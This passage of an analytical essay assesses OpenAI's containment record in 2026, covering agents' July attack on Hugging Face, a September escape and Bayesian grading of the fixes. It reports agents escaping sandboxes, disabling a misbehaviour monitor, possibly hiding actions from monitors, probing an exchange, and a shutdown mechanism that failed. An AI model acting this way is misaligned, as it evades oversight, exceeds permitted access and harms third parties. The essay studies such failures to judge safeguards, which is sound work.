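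The repair of 5 and 6 July fixed the direct cause but did not add the missing safeguard. Responders took the shared service offline, withdrew the credentials that agents had been using, closed the vulnerable parts and brought up a rebuilt version. Less than 48 hours later, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, using a previously unknown weakness.

Whether July counts as a recurrence depends on how long OpenAI had to respond. Counting from 5 July, it had three days, which is very little time for a redesign, although the company itself decided that the tests were ready to resume. Counting from late May, when one of its teams saw the problem, it had six weeks. July is best read as weak evidence about whether OpenAI can fix a failure it has understood, because the responders had not understood this one. It is much better evidence that OpenAI's teams did not pass warnings to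 each other.

### The September repeat

OpenAI could not blame the September escape on a lack of time or information. It had connected its agents to Hugging Face two months earlier, and had spent part of that time on a broad programme covering isolation, monitoring and model training, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The programme was unfinished, and many of OpenAI's tests and training runs remained paused until staff could move them to safer environments.

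One of OpenAI's promises was unusually easy to turn into a prediction. The company said it had designed its network controls so that a single compromise alone would not let anything reach the internet without authorisation. Its first public statement, on 21 July, had been much vaguer. OpenAI (2026) had mentioned strict controls and stronger protections for future tests but set no standard that either could fail to meet. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* observed in August that everyone would soon find out whether the improvements were enough.

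They found out 33 days later. An agent working on an information-search task reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Kahn quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls it a configuration error. The incident contradicted the prediction that matters, that no single fault will let an agent out, although a defender of OpenAI could argue that a configuration error is not a "compromise" and so the company kept its promise as worded. The September incident therefore involved the same missing safeguard as before, though not the same specific error, and OpenAI had had time to add that safeguard.

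The September escape was also far less serious than July's. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages in July and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the September escape involved one agent and no attack. The company also responded much faster. In July, eleven days passed between the renewed internet access and the alert that exposed it. In September, OpenAI stopped the agent in 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026).

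That is about a hundred times faster, but slower than OpenAI's own standard. In August the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and gave staff another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false or pause the activity. OpenAI could meet both limits and still take longer than an hour if the monitors were slow to detect the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for shutting the model down failed, which is a more worrying reason for the delay. Like the email assistant's company, which cut the time to find a leak from nine days to two hours, OpenAI had clearly made real improvements without removing the condition that caused the failure.

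### Whether escapes became rarer

On a simple count, escapes fell sharply. Kahn reports that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents that happened before 20 July, and that the September escape was the first it had reported that happened after that date. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters.

However, this does not establish a lower incident rate. Many of the earlier incidents involved related models and the same few weaknesses, so they are closer to a handful of independent observations than to dozens. OpenAI also ran fewer agents after July, because it had paused training for two weeks and kept other work shut down for longer. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate until it publishes the number of runs. The incident count may also be incomplete, since OpenAI was still finding summer incidents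 in September. The evaluation lab Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn reports that OpenAI did not respond to his questions about it. In October, it was also disclosed that agents had disabled an internal monitoring system (Rao (2026), *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*), but this counts against the August measures only if it happened after them.

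With so little known about exposure, the rate should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and it does not enter the calculation below.

### Grading the measures

The table shows grades for OpenAI's main measures on the ten-point scale introduced earlier. The ranges allow for the possibility that OpenAI set owners and deadlines without publishing them.

| Measure | Cause | Memory | Similar systems | Owner and deadline | Test | Total | Grade |
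|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the known access (July) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1–2 | 0 | 4–5 | Weak or intermediate |
| Independent layers of network isolation (August) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0–2 | 1 | 6–8 | Intermediate or strong |
| Monitor agents' reasoning and page staff (August) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0–2 | 1 | 5–7 | Intermediate |
| Train models to stop when a task is impossible (August) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0–2 | 0 | 4–6 | Weak or intermediate |
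| Clearer rules for raising concerns and stopping runs (August) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0–2 | 0 | 3–5 | Weak (zero for memory) |
| Bar internet access and attack the defences before restarting (October) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 7–8 | Intermediate or strong |

Network isolation got the best grade of the August measures, and it was the one that failed in September. The design was good, but the controls had a gap that a grader cannot detect from a description.

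The rules for raising concerns have the lowest grade, although stalled warnings let the July breach happen. Their total is 5, but they are still graded weak because they depend entirely on people remembering them, and any measure that scores zero for memory is weak. Automatic paging partly compensates, since a monitor can now page a security engineer before a researcher decides that something looks odd, but it would not help with behaviour that the monitors fail to detect.

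OpenAI has good evidence for one of the causes it gives, that agents with an impossible task kept looking for another way to succeed. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed in their messages during the July breach. Teaching models to stop when a task is impossible is therefore a sensible aim, but OpenAI has not published a pass mark for it.

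The company also tested its current monitors on the July records and found that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is useful, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident, so they should do well on it. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public product. That result is even harder to apply, because the hacking tests leave those out on purpose.

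### What outsiders could check

Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did in July but very little of how OpenAI responded. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked for the agents' complete records and $100 million of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes similar pressure from other companies. OpenAI responded by promising a technical report, which it released a month later. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but the terms of their review excluded OpenAI's fixes.

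In October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

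OpenAI tested the October defences itself by having teams of agents try to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. This is a better test than the retrospective one because the attackers were not limited to repeating a known incident. An outsider still cannot tell how hard the agents tried, how many attempts succeeded or whether a final round found no flaws.

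### OpenAI's account and its critics'

In the technical report, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents into the effort. It called the breach a warning shot and said it should never have occurred. OpenAI widened its diagnosis over the summer. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it at first saw mainly a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a developer that wanted only to move on could have stopped at the security flaw.

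Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the diagnosis is still too shallow. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic, and he complains that its report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is strong, because anyone who wants to prevent another incident like the one on 27 June needs to know why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. His first criticism is harder to sustain. In an earlier post, he quotes a journalist's report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the slowdown on "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

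Ajeya Cotra of METR calls an exclusive focus on securing agents' environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look just as hard for holes if their motives stay the same. OpenAI's programme includes work on motives, so her objection doesn't fully apply to it.

The September escape offers some support for each side. OpenAI described a single agent on a search task, not a crowd of agents on a hacking test, which undermines the idea of a rare confluence. An agent again looked for a way out, which supports Cotra, but it needed only an ordinary configuration error, not the greatly superior abilities she warns about. Better engineering could have prevented this particular escape, though OpenAI had just spent two months on engineering.

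### What the pauses cost

Stopping training is expensive, so the pauses might help to separate real change from reputation management. The first pause is weaker evidence of change because OpenAI had already committed to pausing in such a case. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy required a pause if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that OpenAI had put its coming model Astra in that category.

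OpenAI has not supplied the dates needed to tell whether the policy explains the pause. It reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. Kahn dates the pause to late July, which would mean it began before the policy required it. But OpenAI did not reply when asked when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), and it may have had early evidence about Astra before 7 August. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, so the disruption went beyond two weeks of delay.

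The second halt was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models in research. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed six days after the announcement. A late product or a shortage of computing power are poor explanations for this halt, because neither problem goes away in six days. OpenAI did lose research time, but only a modest amount.

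OpenAI's new monitoring may be better evidence than either halt. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI has to commit that computing power every day, and few customers or journalists would notice if it quietly cut back.

OpenAI made the September disclosure promptly, within five days, and reported that its own fix had failed. That would normally be one of the best signs of learning. It is weaker evidence here because, earlier that week, Transluce had published its suspicions about the same weekend, so OpenAI may have expected someone to expose the escape. OpenAI's record of disclosure is also uneven. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes the company's weeks of silence about the German wiki.

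### The calculation

The calculation compares how well each explanation predicts what happened after the August programme. The two pieces of evidence are a repeat incident within five weeks and OpenAI's response to it, with the prompt disclosure and the costly halt counted together. All the likelihoods are illustrative guesses.

Suppose that 10% of developers that had learned effectively would have such a repeat within five weeks, compared with 40% of those whose changes were insufficient and 50% of those that were managing their reputation. Suppose also that 70%, 60% and 20% of these groups, respectively, would respond to a repeat as OpenAI did. At each stage, the assessor multiplies the probability of each explanation by the likelihood of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

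| Explanation | Prior | Prior × likelihood of a repeat | After the repeat | × likelihood of the response | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective learning | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.030 | 0.09 | 0.030 × 0.7 = 0.021 | 0.14 |
| Insufficient change | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.160 | 0.47 | 0.160 × 0.6 = 0.096 | 0.65 |
| Reputation management | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.44 | 0.150 × 0.2 = 0.030 | 0.20 |
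| Total | 1.00 | 0.340 | 1.00 | 0.147 | 0.99 (rounded) |

The September escape lowers the probability of effective learning from 0.30 to 0.09, but it leaves insufficient change and reputation management almost equally likely, at 0.47 and 0.44. A developer that changed too little and one that changed only its image would both be likely to fail again, so the escape doesn't prove that OpenAI was only managing its reputation.

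The response is three times as likely under insufficient change as under reputation management, which moves their probabilities to 0.65 and 0.20 respectively. It barely helps distinguish effective learning from insufficient change, since a sincere developer would respond in much the same way whether or not its earlier work had been good enough.

Other figures give different probabilities, but the order at the top survives.

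| Change to the figures | Effective learning | Insufficient change | Reputation management |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Generous prior (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Sceptical prior (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| A repeat has a likelihood of 0.2 under effective learning | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| The response has a likelihood of 0.4 under reputation management | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
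| Generous prior, and a repeat at 0.2 under effective learning | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Sceptical prior, and the response at 0.4 under reputation management | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

A defender could justify the 0.2 by arguing that more capable agents will sometimes find a gap even in a well-run company, and that this gap did little harm. With a generous prior, that value makes effective learning as probable as insufficient change. A critic could justify the 0.4 by pointing to Transluce and to how short the halt was. With the original prior, reputation management becomes the most probable explanation only if the likelihood of the response under it exceeds 0.64. A developer managing its image would then have to be at least as likely to disclose and halt as one making real changes.

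### Counting the same evidence twice

An assessor can multiply likelihoods only for independent pieces of evidence. News outlets gave the escape, the 2.5 hours, the failed shutdown and the "second pause in three months" separate headlines, but they all come from one event on one weekend.

Counting the same evidence twice can distort the assessment in either direction. A critic might count the escape as one repeat and the second pause as further proof that the August measures failed, using likelihoods of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 each time. Effective learning would then fall to 0.02, and reputation management would become the most likely explanation at 0.53, without any new fact. A defender might treat the disclosure and the halt as two separate signs of good faith, each with likelihoods of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, which would lower reputation management to 0.08. OpenAI announced both on the same day as parts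 of one response, so they get one set of likelihoods.

The grades for the August measures stay out of the calculation for a similar reason. They forecast whether the fixes would hold, and the events of September showed whether they did. The July repeat stays out because it came before the August programme and could not test it. An assessor who thinks it reveals a lasting weakness in how OpenAI handles warnings may lower the prior, but should not also count it as a repeat. OpenAI's decision to give METR and Redwood access slightly favours learning over reputation management, and its dismissal of three safety staff slightly favours the reverse, so the two roughly cancel.

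### The verdict

Insufficient change is the most probable explanation of OpenAI's containment record up to September 2026, with a probability of about 65% on the central figures and between 44% and 65% across the variations. OpenAI did substantial work that made it faster at catching an escaped agent, but the work left a gap of the kind it was supposed to close. We can be fairly confident that the August programme was not good enough, but we should be less confident in the split between insufficient change and reputation management, because it depends on how one reads a single response.

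This verdict does not cover the October measures. A developer that had changed too little by September may have changed enough by October. An assessor who thinks there is a one in four chance of that would move a quarter of the 0.65 to effective learning, raising it from 0.14 to about 0.31. Effective learning would then be almost exactly as likely as it was at the start of the assessment, but reputation management is now less likely.

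The period since then adds little evidence of effective learning. Even if no agent escaped between 1 October and early December, that is about nine weeks, and OpenAI had reported no escape for nearly nine weeks before 20 September. Another repeat, with the likelihoods used above, would lower the probability of effective learning to 0.09 again. Six months without an escape would help if OpenAI also published the number of runs and the number of escape attempts its monitors had blocked. If such a record had a likelihood of 0.8 under effective learning and 0.3 under each of the other hypotheses, the probability of effective learning would rise to about 0.54. A successful drill run by METR or another outside body, with faults unknown to OpenAI's staff, could raise it further.

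The attempted hack of the cryptocurrency exchange could change the verdict in the other direction. If Transluce was right about the attempt, and OpenAI knew of it on 25 September but left it out of its disclosure, the disclosure was selective. An assessor might then change the likelihood of OpenAI's response to 0.2 under effective learning, 0.4 under insufficient change and 0.6 under reputation management. Reputation management would become the most probable explanation of the record up to September, at 0.56, followed by insufficient change at 0.40 and effective learning at 0.04.
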